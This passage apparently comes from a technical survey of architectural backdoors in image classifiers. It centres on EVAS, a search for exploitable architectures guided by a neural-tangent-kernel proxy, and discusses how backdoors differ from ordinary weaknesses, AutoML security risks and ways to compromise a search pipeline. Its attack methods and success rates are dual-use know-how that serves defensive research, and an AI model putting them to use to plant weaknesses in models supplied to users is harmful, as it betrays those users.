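Let e be the list of errors, meaning each output minus its desired value. With squared error, one step of gradient descent changes the parameters by −η·Jᵀe, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. To a good approximation, the outputs then change by J times this amount:

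change in outputs ≈ −η · JJᵀ · e

The matrix Θ = JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel, which gives the correction one training step makes for any set of errors.

Two small examples show what the kernel measures. In network A, the first parameter raises both outputs equally, while the second raises one and lowers the other:

J = [1, 1; 1, −1], so Θ = [2, 0; 0, 2]

(A semicolon separates the rows.) An error in one output leads to a correction of that output only. In network B, both parameters push both outputs in the same direction by similar amounts:

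J = [1, 1; 1, 0.8], so Θ = [2, 1.8; 1.8, 1.64]

Training can quickly raise both outputs of network B together, but it has great difficulty raising one while lowering the other.

The eigenvalues of Θ quantify this. Each eigenvalue μ belongs to a particular combination of outputs, and one training step multiplies the error in that combination by 1 − ημ, so the network learns combinations with larger eigenvalues faster. Network A's eigenvalues are both 2, while Network B's are 3.63 and 0.011.

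A larger step size would speed up the slow combination, but the largest eigenvalue sets a limit, because errors grow instead of shrinking once η exceeds 2/μ_max. How hard the network is to train therefore depends on the ratio of the two extremes, called the condition number:

κ = μ_max / μ_min

For network A, κ is 1, so a single step with η = 1/μ_max removes the whole error. For network B, κ is about 329. With the same rule for η, each step reduces the slow error by 0.3%, so halving it takes about 228 steps.

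In infinitely wide networks, the kernel stays constant during training, so its initial value determines how the network learns. In real networks the kernel changes, so its initial value is only a forecast of how they will learn. Chen, Gong and Wang used this forecast in 2021 to rank architectures without training them, preferring a low κ. Their measure is a zero-cost proxy of the kind described earlier.

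(Pang and colleagues define the kernel for a network whose outputs are class probabilities. Probabilities always add up to one, so the smallest eigenvalue would strictly be zero and κ would be infinite. Their reported scores are finite and must come from a slightly different calculation, for example one on the raw class scores before their conversion to probabilities.)

### Why a low value should predict attack success

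EVAS applies the same measure to the trigger generator. Pang and colleagues pass each image through the generator and then through an untrained classifier. They compute the kernel from how the final output depends on the generator's weights φ alone, and average it over many images and many random settings of the classifier's weights.

A low κ means that the generator could quickly learn to move the classifier's output in any direction. Because of the averaging, this holds for the architecture in general rather than for one set of weights. Pang and colleagues reason that an architecture is easy to attack if a generator learns easily through it. This is a hypothesis, since the kernel describes an untrained classifier and the attack targets a trained one.

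They tested the hypothesis on 900 random architectures from the search space of Dong and colleagues. For each one they computed κ, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, measured its clean accuracy, trained a generator against it, and measured the attack success rate. They report a strong negative correlation between κ and attack success, but give no coefficient. Clean accuracy was mostly between 80% and 95% and correlated little with κ.

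For comparison, they also computed the classifier's ordinary condition number κ, which describes how easily the classifier itself learns, and this time they gave correlation coefficients, as Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of architecture pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. The classifier's κ had a τ of −0.385 with clean accuracy, so the network with the lower κ was the more accurate one in about 69% of pairs. Its τ with attack success was only 0.100. Standard proxy scores of this kind would therefore not reveal the weakness that EVAS looks for.

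A smaller set of published values allows a rough check of the central correlation. Pang and colleagues list the score, clean accuracy and attack success rate for the cell that EVAS found and for 24 variants that differ from it in one or two connections. Across these 25 cells, Kendall's τ between score and attack success works out at −0.37, and the cell with the lower score was easier to attack in 205 of 300 pairs. This correlation is moderate, but variants of a single cell are not a random sample, and the correlation among the 900 may be stronger.

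The same list shows that the score can be unreliable for an individual cell. The EVAS cell has the lowest score, 3.48, and an attack success rate of 81.51%, but the variant with the next lowest score, 3.68, reaches only 46.76%. An auditor could treat a low score as a reason to test a suspicious architecture further, but not as proof of a weakness.

### The evolutionary search

With the proxy score in place, the search itself is simple. It starts with a pool of 50 random cells and computes the score of each. In every round it does the following:

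1. It draws ten cells from the pool and picks the one with the lowest score.
2. It copies this cell and replaces the operation on a connection with a random alternative.
3. It scores the new cell and puts it in the pool in place of the oldest one.

After 4,000 rounds, the search returns the cell with the best score. It trains neither a classifier nor a generator at any point.

The search computes about 4,050 scores in a space of only about 6,500 distinct cells, so it can cover a substantial part of the space even if it scores some cells more than once. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether the same procedure would find anything in a space of 10¹⁸ architectures.

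The score also leaves out clean accuracy, which is half of the attack objective. Pang and colleagues found that architectures with higher attack success tended to have lower accuracy (τ = −0.390). They infer from this trade-off that a search for vulnerability alone can still find accurate architectures, but the trade-off suggests that such a search would favor less accurate ones. The EVAS cell is accurate, more so than any of its 24 variants, but because the search did not select for accuracy, another run might not find an accurate cell.

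### Attack success with a generator trained on the same model

Pang and colleagues compared the EVAS cell with ResNet18 and with two random cells from the same search space. They found the EVAS cell on CIFAR-10 and used it unchanged on two harder datasets. CIFAR-100 has the same image size but 100 classes, and ImageNet16 consists of ImageNet photographs in 120 classes, reduced to 16×16 pixels. For each architecture and dataset, they trained a classifier on clean data and then a generator specifically for that classifier:

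| Dataset | Measure | EVAS cell | ResNet18 | Random cell I | Random cell II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 94.26% | 96.10% | 91.91% | 92.05% |
| | Attack success | 81.51% | 59.73% | 53.21% | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | 71.54% | 78.10% | 67.09% | 67.15% |
| | Attack success | 60.97% | 53.53% | 42.41% | 47.17% |
| ImageNet16 | Clean accuracy | 45.92% | 47.62% | 39.33% | 39.48% |
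| | Attack success | 55.83% | 42.28% | 37.45% | 32.15% |

The EVAS cell is the easiest to attack on all three datasets. Its lead over ResNet18 is 21.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 7.4 on CIFAR-100 and 13.6 on ImageNet16. The cell was found on one dataset but is also the weakest on the other two, which suggests that the weakness comes from the architecture rather than from particular images. However, each dataset required a new generator, so an attack made for one dataset does not carry over to the others.

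The attack also has considerable success on architectures that were not selected for weakness. ResNet18 classified more than half of all CIFAR-10 images carrying the generator's triggers as the target class, whereas a trigger with no effect would achieve about 10%. The next section discusses whether the extra success on the EVAS cell should be called a backdoor.

A victim who chose by accuracy alone would have little reason to pick the EVAS cell, because ResNet18 is more accurate on every dataset. But the cell is more accurate than both random cells and would pass as a reasonable result of an ordinary search.

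### Fine-tuning and retraining

The table above gives results for an attacker who has the victim's exact weights, since the generator learned from the same trained classifier it then attacked. In EVAS's threat model, the attacker does not have these weights. Pang and colleagues therefore ran two further tests in which the generator stayed fixed while the classifier changed.

In the fine-tuning test, they trained the attacked classifier for another 50 epochs on clean data. This represents a victim who downloads a complete model. In the retraining test, they discarded the weights, chose a new random start and trained the classifier again on the same clean dataset. The attack success rates were as follows:

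| Dataset | Architecture | Original model | After fine-tuning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EVAS cell | 81.51% | 74.40% | 64.57% |
| | ResNet18 | 59.73% | 53.87% | 31.15% |
| | Random cell I | 53.21% | 45.81% | 39.72% |
| | Random cell II | 47.04% | 45.16% | 45.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | EVAS cell | 60.97% | 53.50% | 49.47% |
| | ResNet18 | 53.53% | 50.42% | 44.39% |
| | Random cell I | 42.41% | 38.91% | 35.80% |
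| | Random cell II | 47.17% | 25.41% | 39.24% |

The retraining test matches the stated threat model best. The attacker supplies only the architecture and prepares the generator on a private copy, and the victim trains another copy from a different random start. The test still favours the attacker in one respect, because both copies learn from the same dataset. A victim with private data would be a harder target, but Pang and colleagues did not test this case.

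On CIFAR-10, the fixed generator succeeds on 64.57% of images with the retrained EVAS cell, compared with 31.15% with the retrained ResNet18. Retraining barely changed the EVAS cell's clean accuracy, which was 94.18%. A success rate of about two in three is useful to an attacker, but it is far less dependable than a built-in trigger detector that works every time.

On CIFAR-100 the advantage over ResNet18 shrinks to about five points (49.47% against 44.39%). Pang and colleagues tested a single EVAS cell and report neither repeated runs nor error bars, so it is hard to know whether a gap of this size would reappear. Other results suggest considerable random variation. For example, attack success on random cell II fell to 25.41% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 but only to 39.24% after full retraining, although retraining changes the weights far more.

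Pang and colleagues' data do not strongly support their claim that the EVAS cell leads after retraining partly because its weakness depends less on the weights than other architectures' weaknesses do. If the claim were right, the EVAS cell should keep a larger share of its original attack success than the others. On CIFAR-10 it kept 79%, compared with 52% for ResNet18, 75% for random cell I and 96% for random cell II. On CIFAR-100 it kept 81%, the smallest share of the four, and the others kept 83% to 84%. A simpler explanation is that the EVAS cell leads mostly because its attack success was higher before retraining. The exception is its lead over ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where ResNet18 lost nearly half of its original success rate.

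The paper also says that the search enforces insensitivity to the initial random weights, citing the attack objective. However, this requirement comes from the proxy score, which averages over random weights, and is not in the objective.

Three of the eight clean accuracies reported after retraining are identical, to two decimal places, to those reported before it: 71.54% for the EVAS cell on CIFAR-100, and 91.91% and 67.09% for random cell I on the two datasets. Each test set contains 10,000 images, so two independent training runs would have to classify exactly the same number correctly, which is unlikely to happen three times by chance. A copying error in the table could explain the matches, and the attack success rates do not show the same pattern. Anyone repeating the experiment should still check these values first.

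Pang and colleagues also tested a stronger attacker who can slip a few triggered images into the victim's fine-tuning data, which sharply raises the success rate. They then tested EVAS against three standard backdoor defences. Later sections cover both experiments.

### Why one search succeeded and the other did not

The search space of EVAS also lacks anything like the exponentials and products of the checkerboard detector, so the richness of the search space does not explain the different outcomes.

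EVAS instead relaxes the task. Bober-Irizar and colleagues fixed the trigger before the search and needed an architecture that would respond to it after any training. Pang and colleagues needed only an architecture through which a generator could learn to steer the output, and they trained the generator after the classifier. Their attack therefore relies less on the architecture and more on the generator. The two experiments also differ in dataset, search method and measure of success, and nobody has run EVAS with a fixed trigger or the modified DARTS with a generator. The two search methods therefore cannot be compared directly.

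### Swapping one convolution for another

Five of the EVAS cell's six connections carry a convolution, either 1×1 or 3×3, and the sixth is a skip connection from the first node to the last. A 1×1 convolution combines the colour channels or features at a single position, while a 3×3 convolution also takes in the neighbouring positions. To find out what makes the cell easier to attack, Pang and colleagues kept the skip connection, varied the other five connections between the two convolutions, and measured all 2⁵ = 32 resulting cells on CIFAR-10.

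Clean accuracy ranged only from 91.66% to 94.67%, while attack success ranged from 48.46% to 87.05%. A user who compared these cells by accuracy would see almost no difference between the safest and the most vulnerable.

However, only two of the 32 cells have an attack success rate above 70%, one at 79.74% and the other at 87.05%. The average is 60.0%, practically the same as ResNet18's 59.73%, and half of the cells are below 58%. A layout with many convolutions and one skip connection therefore does not make a cell unusually vulnerable.

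No single connection accounts for the difference either. For any one of the five connections, the cells with a 1×1 convolution there and the cells with a 3×3 convolution there differ by at most 5.5 points on average. Yet in the weakest cell, changing any one of the five convolutions lowers the attack success rate drastically:

| Change to the cell with 87.05% | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
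| None | 87.05% | 94.26% |
| Connection from node 0 to node 1 | 52.56% | 92.77% |
| Connection from node 0 to node 2 | 59.88% | 94.16% |
| Connection from node 1 to node 2 | 57.20% | 94.36% |
| Connection from node 1 to node 3 | 48.46% | 94.13% |
| Connection from node 2 to node 3 | 53.97% | 93.45% |

The hardest cell to attack in the set differs from the easiest by a single convolution. If these values are reproducible, the weakness depends on the exact combination of operations. A defender could then often remove it with one small change and almost no loss of accuracy, but a reviewer could not recognise it from any individual part. Otherwise, the two highest values may be partly due to chance in training the classifier or the generator. One run per cell is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

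A discrepancy in the paper makes this doubt more concrete. Pang and colleagues report 81.51% for the EVAS cell elsewhere, but none of the 32 cells has that figure. The cell with 87.05% is probably the EVAS cell, because it is the only one in the set with the same clean accuracy, 94.26%. If so, a second cell also appears twice, with 46.76% in the list of variants and 52.56% among the 32 combinations. Two measurements of the same architecture would then differ by five to six points, at least as much as the EVAS cell's advantage over ResNet18 after retraining on CIFAR-100.

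### The shortcut hypothesis

Pang and colleagues hypothesise that certain combinations of 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions create "shortcuts" in the architecture that recognise trigger patterns, and they describe the search for causes as ongoing work. The results for the 32 combinations are consistent with this hypothesis, since some are much easier to attack than others. But the results do not show that the cell recognises triggers, or identify a path through it that carries the trigger's effect. An architecture could also be easy to attack because small changes to the input have an unusually large effect on its output, even if it has no special path for triggers.

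Two other observations in the paper bear on the hypothesis, and neither confirms it. Pang and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that most influence a classification, to two triggered images that the model assigned to the same target class. The highlighted regions differed, which suggests that the triggers act on different features. This would be unexpected if a single shortcut handled all the triggers, but two images are very little evidence.

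They also compared the highlighted regions across architectures for 100 clean images. They divided the area shared by two regions by the total area the two cover, which gives 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap. The average was between 0.597 and 0.638 for pairs among the EVAS cell and the two random cells, and between 0.518 and 0.537 when one of these cells was paired with ResNet18. So on clean images, the EVAS cell looked like any other cell from its search space. It could still have a shortcut that acts only on triggered images, but these heatmaps would not help a reviewer find it.

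Pang and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would have to interrupt a suspected path in a trained classifier and check whether the attack fails while accuracy on clean inputs holds.

Later work sometimes presents the hypothesis as established fact. Childress and colleagues write that EVAS adds a malicious reward term to the search and steers it towards architectures with a dormant "shortcut" subgraph, which a specific trigger pattern activates. EVAS actually ranks cells only by the generator's condition number, not by an accuracy-based reward with an added term. Its triggers differ from image to image, and no one has located a dormant subgraph in the cell. The description fits a built-in trigger detector much better. An auditor who relied on it would look for a hidden branch in the EVAS cell, which contains only convolutions and a skip connection.

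### Follow-up work since 2023

No one appears to have published an independent replication of EVAS as of October 2026, although one under a different name could easily go unnoticed. The EVAS paper by Pang and colleagues has few citations for a conference publication of this kind. An undated entry in Stony Brook University's research portal lists three in Scopus, a database of academic literature. The code is public, and the search space is small enough that another group could train many copies of the EVAS cell and its variants to measure how much the results vary.

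Researchers have continued to work on architectural backdoors, but mostly on deliberately designed ones. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) names NAS as one way a backdoored model could reach a user. Its own method modifies an existing architecture, with ResNet-18 as the example, rather than searching for one, and it can add the backdoor to an already trained model. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* also uses deliberately designed backdoors, which exploit the joint processing of several users' requests.

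In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) attack the search process by manipulating the data it uses. They aim to make the search choose a less accurate architecture, rather than one that responds to a trigger. The evidence that a search can find exploitable architectures, as EVAS did, therefore still comes from one cell, from one group, in a search space of small image classifiers.

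## Where an ordinary weakness ends and a backdoor begins

Pang and colleagues describe the EVAS cell as an architecture with an inherent backdoor. But the same kind of trigger generator also succeeded against ResNet18 on more than half of all images, and few people would say that ResNet18 has a backdoor. The word affects what a user should look for, because "backdoor" suggests that someone hid a mechanism, while a weakness can occur in any architecture.

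### Four criteria and four cases

Four properties might separate a backdoor from an ordinary weakness: someone created it on purpose, only the attacker can use the trigger, the architecture is much easier to exploit than ordinary ones, and the problem survives retraining from scratch. The table applies them to four cases. In one, an ordinary network is attacked with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the network misclassify them. In another, a search run without malicious intent happens to return a cell identical to the EVAS cell.

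| Case | On purpose | Only the attacker can use it | Large gap over ordinary architectures | Survives retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in trigger detector | Yes | As long as the pattern stays secret | Yes | Yes |
| EVAS cell | Yes | No | On CIFAR-10 yes, on CIFAR-100 hardly | In part |
| Ordinary network, adversarial examples | No | No | No | Yes |
| Identical cell from an honest search | No | No | Same as the EVAS cell | Same as the EVAS cell |

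### Intent

An honest developer could easily arrive at the EVAS cell. Pang and colleagues made 32 cells by swapping convolutions. The most exploitable of these, probably the EVAS cell, ranks ninth in clean accuracy, 0.41 percentage points behind the best. None of the 24 variants with other operations on two of its connections is more accurate, so an evolutionary search that rewards accuracy and tries only those variants would keep the cell.

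The honest developer's file and the attacker's file would then contain the same operations and connections, and a user who trained either would face the same risk. Nobody can tell the supplier's intent from the architecture, but it still matters for what the user does next. A user who learns that a supplier searched for a weak architecture should distrust that supplier's other releases, while an honest developer would probably want to fix the problem.

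Unusual structure is also weak evidence of a backdoor. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that searched architectures are often hard to interpret, which gives attackers an opportunity to add something malicious.

Some researchers leave intent out of the definition of a backdoor. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet for counterparts to 20 types of backdoor attack in the literature. They found 315 "natural backdoors", of which existing scanners designed for injected backdoors could detect at most 65. They consider natural backdoors as dangerous as injected ones because attackers can exploit both equally. By this definition the EVAS cell may well have a backdoor, but so do many networks that nobody tampered with, and a user can no longer tell from the word whether to suspect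 the supplier.

### A trigger only the attacker can use

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that a backdoor differs from naturally occurring adversarial examples, which anyone can potentially exploit, because using it requires a secret key that only the malicious trainer and associates have. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a key and sells applicants a service that changes a few bits of their application so that the bank approves the loan. Applicants would not pay for this service if they could easily find the right changes themselves.

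One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a digital-signature check to a classifier. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The altered network contains only the public key. It treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and it changes the output when the signature is valid. A reviewer who finds the check still cannot produce a new valid signature, even after seeing many triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues call this resistance to copying from examples non-replicability.

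The checkerboard detector gives its owner much less protection, because anyone who finds it in the architecture file can work out the pattern and use it.

A secret key does not guarantee an advantage, however. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much the key adds. They study an attack that makes two different inputs produce almost the same output. The trainer picks a secret vector z and chooses the random numbers A in the network's first layer so that Az is close to zero. Then for any input x:

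A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

The later layers receive nearly the same values for x + z as for x, so they give nearly the same answer. Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of this backdoor as a ratio:

strength = (smallest output difference an efficient outsider can find) / (largest output difference the key holder gets)

If the outsider can get no closer than 0.1 while the key always achieves 0.001 or less, the strength is 100. A strength of 1 or less means that the key gives its holder no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the strength of their own construction grows exponentially with the ratio of the first layer's inputs to its outputs. The construction assumes that this layer stays frozen. They also report that one of the 2022 constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, although deliberately planted and provably well hidden, has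 a strength below 1, so an outsider can do better without the key.

The EVAS attacker has no key. The attacker publishes the architecture, trains a private copy and trains a generator against that copy. An outsider can repeat the training with the public architecture and similar data. The attacker knows in advance that this cell is worth attacking, but an outsider can compute the same proxy score or simply try the attack. Pang and colleagues did not compare the attacker's generator with an outsider's, but nothing in their method would make the attacker's better, so by analogy with the ratio above, the strength would be about 1.

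### The size of the gap

To help tell a backdoor from an ordinary weakness, an auditor can measure how much easier an architecture is to exploit than ordinary ones. A built-in detector clearly counts as a backdoor by this measure, because its trigger fully controls the altered network but has little effect on the original. For the EVAS cell, the result depends on the dataset. After retraining, its attack success rate was 33.4 percentage points higher than ResNet18's on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 points higher on CIFAR-100.

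Pang and colleagues' definition leaves open the threshold for how large the gap must be. If attack success stands in for their objective, ResNet18 would also count as exploitable at a threshold of 55% on CIFAR-10, while at 70%, only the EVAS cell would count among the four architectures they compared.

Selection alone also produces a gap, because the most exploitable of many measured architectures will be worse than average. The cell is unusual only if it stands well apart from the others, and the 32 swapped cells offer some evidence that it does. Without the two highest, their attack success rates average 58.4% with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, and the top cell's 87.05% is almost six standard deviations above that average. Each figure comes from a single run, though, so part of the distance may be chance.

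*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that data poisoning raises a similar problem. Without information about the structure of the training data, a defender cannot distinguish a planted backdoor from a naturally occurring feature, and so has to assume something about how the two differ. An auditor who judges an architecture by its gap also has to assume which architectures count as ordinary.

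### Survival of retraining

Ordinary weaknesses also survive retraining. A network retrained in the usual way is still vulnerable to adversarial examples, although not necessarily to the same ones. In Pang and colleagues' own baselines, even a fixed generator fooled the retrained networks on a large share of images.

Some clear backdoors do not survive when a user discards the weights and retrains. The construction of Bogdanov and colleagues depends on the random numbers in the first layer, so drawing new ones removes it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, by adding one layer, so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A backdoor in such a network survives fine-tuning but is lost if the user discards the weights. For backdoors and ordinary weaknesses alike, survival therefore indicates whether the problem lies in the architecture or in the weights.

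### What honest searches return

The honest search in the table has real examples. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang et al., USENIX Security Symposium, 2022) tested whether ordinary NAS produces networks that are easier to attack, comparing ten networks from NAS methods, including DARTS, with seven hand-designed ones, including ResNet. None of these networks was meant to be vulnerable. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were close, at 96.7% to 97.2% for the searched networks and 95.1% to 96.8% for the hand-designed ones.

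Pang and colleagues ran five types of attack and found the searched networks generally more vulnerable to each:

| Attack | Attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Move an image into a chosen class with small changes | Over 90% success on searched networks for the easiest target class and over 75% for the hardest (CIFAR-10) |
| Poisoning | Lower accuracy with random labels in the training data | Searched networks lost 4 points more accuracy when 20% of the labels were random (CIFAR-100) |
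| Backdoor injection | Make the network learn a trigger | Close to 100% success on most searched networks, with under 3 points of clean accuracy lost (CIFAR-10) |
| Functionality stealing | Train a copy from the network's answers | Average cross-entropy between copy and original of 1.16 for two searched networks and 1.35 for two hand-designed ones (CIFAR-10) |
| Membership inference | Find out whether an image was in the training data | Average score more than 0.05 higher for searched networks (CIFAR-100) |

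(A lower cross-entropy means a closer copy. The averages here cover all 16 pairings of original and copy that the paper lists for two searched and two hand-designed networks. In membership inference, a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.)

The adversarial examples are closest to the EVAS attack. Pang and colleagues took 1,000 test images and repeatedly changed each one in the direction that most favoured the target class, within a fixed limit per pixel. The easiest target was the class the network ranked second most likely, and the hardest was the least likely class. The searched networks also did worse when the attacker could only query them. The difference shrinks as the limit per pixel grows, because the attack then succeeds on nearly every network.

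One comparison in the paper exaggerates the difference between searched and hand-designed networks. With changes limited to 4 brightness levels out of 255, more than 300 of the 1,000 images fooled seven searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled seven hand-designed ones. But there were ten searched networks and only seven hand-designed ones, so an image had to fool every hand-designed network to be counted, while it could fail on three of the searched ones.

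### Fast early learning as an explanation

Pang and colleagues trace the difference to how NAS evaluates candidates. Most methods, including DARTS, evaluate a candidate long before it is fully trained. This favours architectures that learn quickly at the start. Pang and colleagues argue that such architectures share two properties.

A smooth loss, whose gradient changes slowly from one point to the next, helps both a developer who adjusts weights by gradient descent and an attacker who adjusts pixels. If L is the smoothness constant, a step of length s changes the gradient by at most L·s. Suppose the loss falls at a rate of 1 in some direction and the attacker takes a step of 0.1 that way. With L = 2, the rate changes by at most 0.2, so the loss is still falling at the end of the step. With L = 20, the rate can change by 2, so the loss may be rising by then. Pang and colleagues prove that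 smoothness in the weights carries over to the input if each layer's weights are normalised.

The other property is low gradient variance, which means that different training examples would change the weights in similar ways. Before training, the variance was more than a hundred times lower in the searched networks than in the hand-designed ones. During training, it grew in the searched networks and barely changed in the hand-designed ones. The large difference is therefore between untrained networks, but the adversarial-example attacks target trained ones.

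For poisoning, Pang and colleagues use a known bound on how far the training loss remains above its optimum:

expected excess loss ≤ (D² + σ²·Σα²) / Σ(2α − L·α²)

Here D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones, σ² is an upper bound on the gradient variance, and the sums run over the step sizes α. A smaller σ or L lowers the bound, so the network is likely to fit its training data more closely, including any wrong labels. The bound only limits how bad the fit can be, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

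Later results from the same group do not fit this explanation well. In the EVAS paper, the classifier's own condition number barely correlated with attack success, and architectures that should learn fast were, if anything, slightly harder to attack. That measurement used a trigger generator and a much smaller search space, so it does not refute the earlier finding about adversarial examples, but it does suggest that fast learning does not cause every weakness.

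### What the random architecture shows

Pang and colleagues drew one of the ten "searched" networks at random from the search space, which makes it a control. It should be about as vulnerable as the other nine if the search space alone is responsible for the vulnerability, and should differ from them if the search strategy contributes.

Pang and colleagues found that all the networks except the random one were similarly vulnerable to both backdoor injection and membership inference. They conclude that the vulnerability probably comes from particular properties of the architectures that searches select. The EVAS paper provides weak support from another search space, because its two random cells were harder to attack than ResNet18 when the generator was trained on the same model.

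A single random architecture could be unusual by chance. Separating the effect of the search strategy from that of the search space would take dozens of random architectures, each tested with the same attacks. Pang and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Devaguptapu and colleagues that also found searched networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Remedies and their costs

Pang and colleagues found that the nine selected cells tend to be shallow and wide. Their longest path has about three connections on average, and much of their width is in nodes attached directly to the input. Five of the nine have more than one skip connection. Skip connections let gradients pass through easily, which helps both training and attacks.

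Two remedies follow from this. A developer can make the cells deeper, by rewiring them or by giving candidates more training steps before judging them. The developer can also discourage skip connections during the search or replace them with convolutions afterwards. Pang and colleagues tried both on a DARTS cell with CIFAR-10:

| Version | Adversarial success, easiest / hardest target | Injected backdoor success | Clean accuracy lost to the injected backdoor | Membership inference score |
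|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% / 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 0.562 |
| Deeper | 88.3% / 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% / 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0% / 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 0.527 |

Together the changes cut the membership score's margin over guessing by more than half, but adversarial examples for the easiest target still succeed on 82% of images. The extra training steps also slow the search. Both changes, especially the deeper cell, made the network more vulnerable to poisoning, perhaps because deeper cells are also harder to fit to clean data.

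Pang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. This made the DARTS network about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed ones. The network from DrNAS, a later differentiable method, remained less accurate and less robust.

These remedies offer little help with the EVAS cell. It has one skip connection, and its longest path has three connections, the most its search space allows. The 32 swapped cells all share this layout, and most are much harder to attack, so neither shallowness nor an excess of skip connections explains the EVAS cell's weakness.

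### The case that EVAS found a backdoor

The argument for calling the EVAS cell's weakness a backdoor has five steps:

1. The attacker chose the architecture because it is easy to exploit.
2. A victim who trains it on clean data gets a model that works normally on unmodified images.
3. The attacker can add triggers that make this model choose the target class.
4. The architecture is responsible, because the same procedure works less well on others.
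5. A weakness that someone chose on purpose, that normal use does not reveal and that gives this person control is a backdoor.

The deliberate choice follows from the threat model, and the cell's accuracy on clean inputs is evidence that it behaves normally. The third step holds only in part, because many triggers fail on the retrained cell. It also holds to a considerable degree for ordinary networks. After retraining, the attack success rate on ResNet18 was 48% of the EVAS cell's rate on CIFAR-10 and 90% of it on CIFAR-100, so the generator accounts for most of the effect on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset.

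The generator may also be more powerful than an ordinary adversarial attack. Pang and colleagues limited the change per pixel when they studied networks found by automated search, but the EVAS objective has no such limit. If a generator paints much of an aeroplane over a bird, "aeroplane" is hardly a wrong answer.

The fourth step lacks an important control. Pang and colleagues compared the EVAS cell with ResNet18 and two random cells, but not with cells found by an accuracy-driven search in the same space. If such searches tend to return more vulnerable networks, some of the EVAS cell's lead might be typical of searched cells. The triggers escaped two standard detectors on ResNet18 and the random cells as well as on the EVAS cell, so escaping detection does not set the EVAS cell apart. Pang and colleagues attribute the escape mainly to the triggers being input-specific.

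The disagreement is mostly about the definition in the fifth step. Under the criterion of Goldwasser and colleagues, EVAS did not find a backdoor, because anyone can train a generator and no secret is involved. A defender of the label can reply that this standard is too strict, since the checkerboard detector has no cryptographic key either and researchers agree that it is a backdoor. The EVAS attacker also has a practical head start, knowing which architecture to attack and being able to prepare the generator before the victim deploys the model. Childress and colleagues likewise treat AutoML vulnerabilities as a category of architectural attack, alongside modified sub-networks and compiler-inserted backdoors.

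Outsiders can do almost nothing with the checkerboard detector until they discover the pattern, but with the EVAS cell they can from the start do what the attacker does. On present evidence, "searched-for weakness" is therefore a more accurate term than "backdoor", even though the attack is deliberate and harms the user. The case for "backdoor" would be much stronger if someone found a path in the cell that responds specifically to triggers, or showed that the attacker's generator works better on the victim's model than one an outsider trains.

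### Adding a few poisoned images

In one variant of EVAS, the attacker does have an exclusive advantage. Pang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can add images carrying the generator's triggers to the victim's fine-tuning data. When these images made up 0.01% of the data, attack success rose to about 100% with no loss of clean accuracy. That would be five images in a fine-tuning set of 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

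The victim's model now learns to respond to the triggers of one particular generator. An outsider without that generator would probably benefit less, so the generator's weights act somewhat like a secret key. But this part of the attack works through the training data and ends up in the victim's weights, so retraining from scratch on clean data removes it and leaves the original weakness.

Pang and colleagues present the result as evidence that data poisoning can greatly enhance architectural backdoors, but they plotted it only for the EVAS cell and reported no baseline architecture. Poisoning also works on ordinary networks, as BadNets did on VGG-11. The EVAS result is striking because so few poisoned images were enough, but without a baseline we can't tell whether the cell or the generator made that possible. The test could be repeated on ResNet18 and the two random cells with the same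 share of poisoned images to find out. If they also reached 100%, the search would have contributed little to this variant.

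## Other points at which an architecture search can be compromised

In the architectural attacks described so far, the attacker supplied an architecture and the victim trained it. Users can avoid this by running the search themselves, but the search still depends on things other people made, including the training images, the list of permitted operations, the code that scores candidates, sometimes a pretrained supernet, and the software that exports the finished model.

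The table lists these routes roughly in the order a search reaches them. None of the experiments produced a backdoor that both came out of a victim's own search and survived retraining from scratch.

| What the attacker corrupts | What experiments have shown | As a route to a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Data used during the search | Slightly less accurate architectures | Not demonstrated |
| Search space | Networks with up to 90% error | Only proposed |
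| Language model that writes the search space | No experiments | Only proposed |
| Objective | No experiments in a victim's own search | Only proposed |
| Supernet | A backdoor active only in chosen sub-networks | Demonstrated, but in the weights |
| Export | Backdoors added to the graph of a finished model | Demonstrated for the graph, only proposed for a search pipeline |

### Data used during the search

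DARTS uses data to choose the architecture as well as to train the weights. Poisoned images can therefore change which architecture it chooses, and the change remains even if the victim later trains that architecture on clean data.

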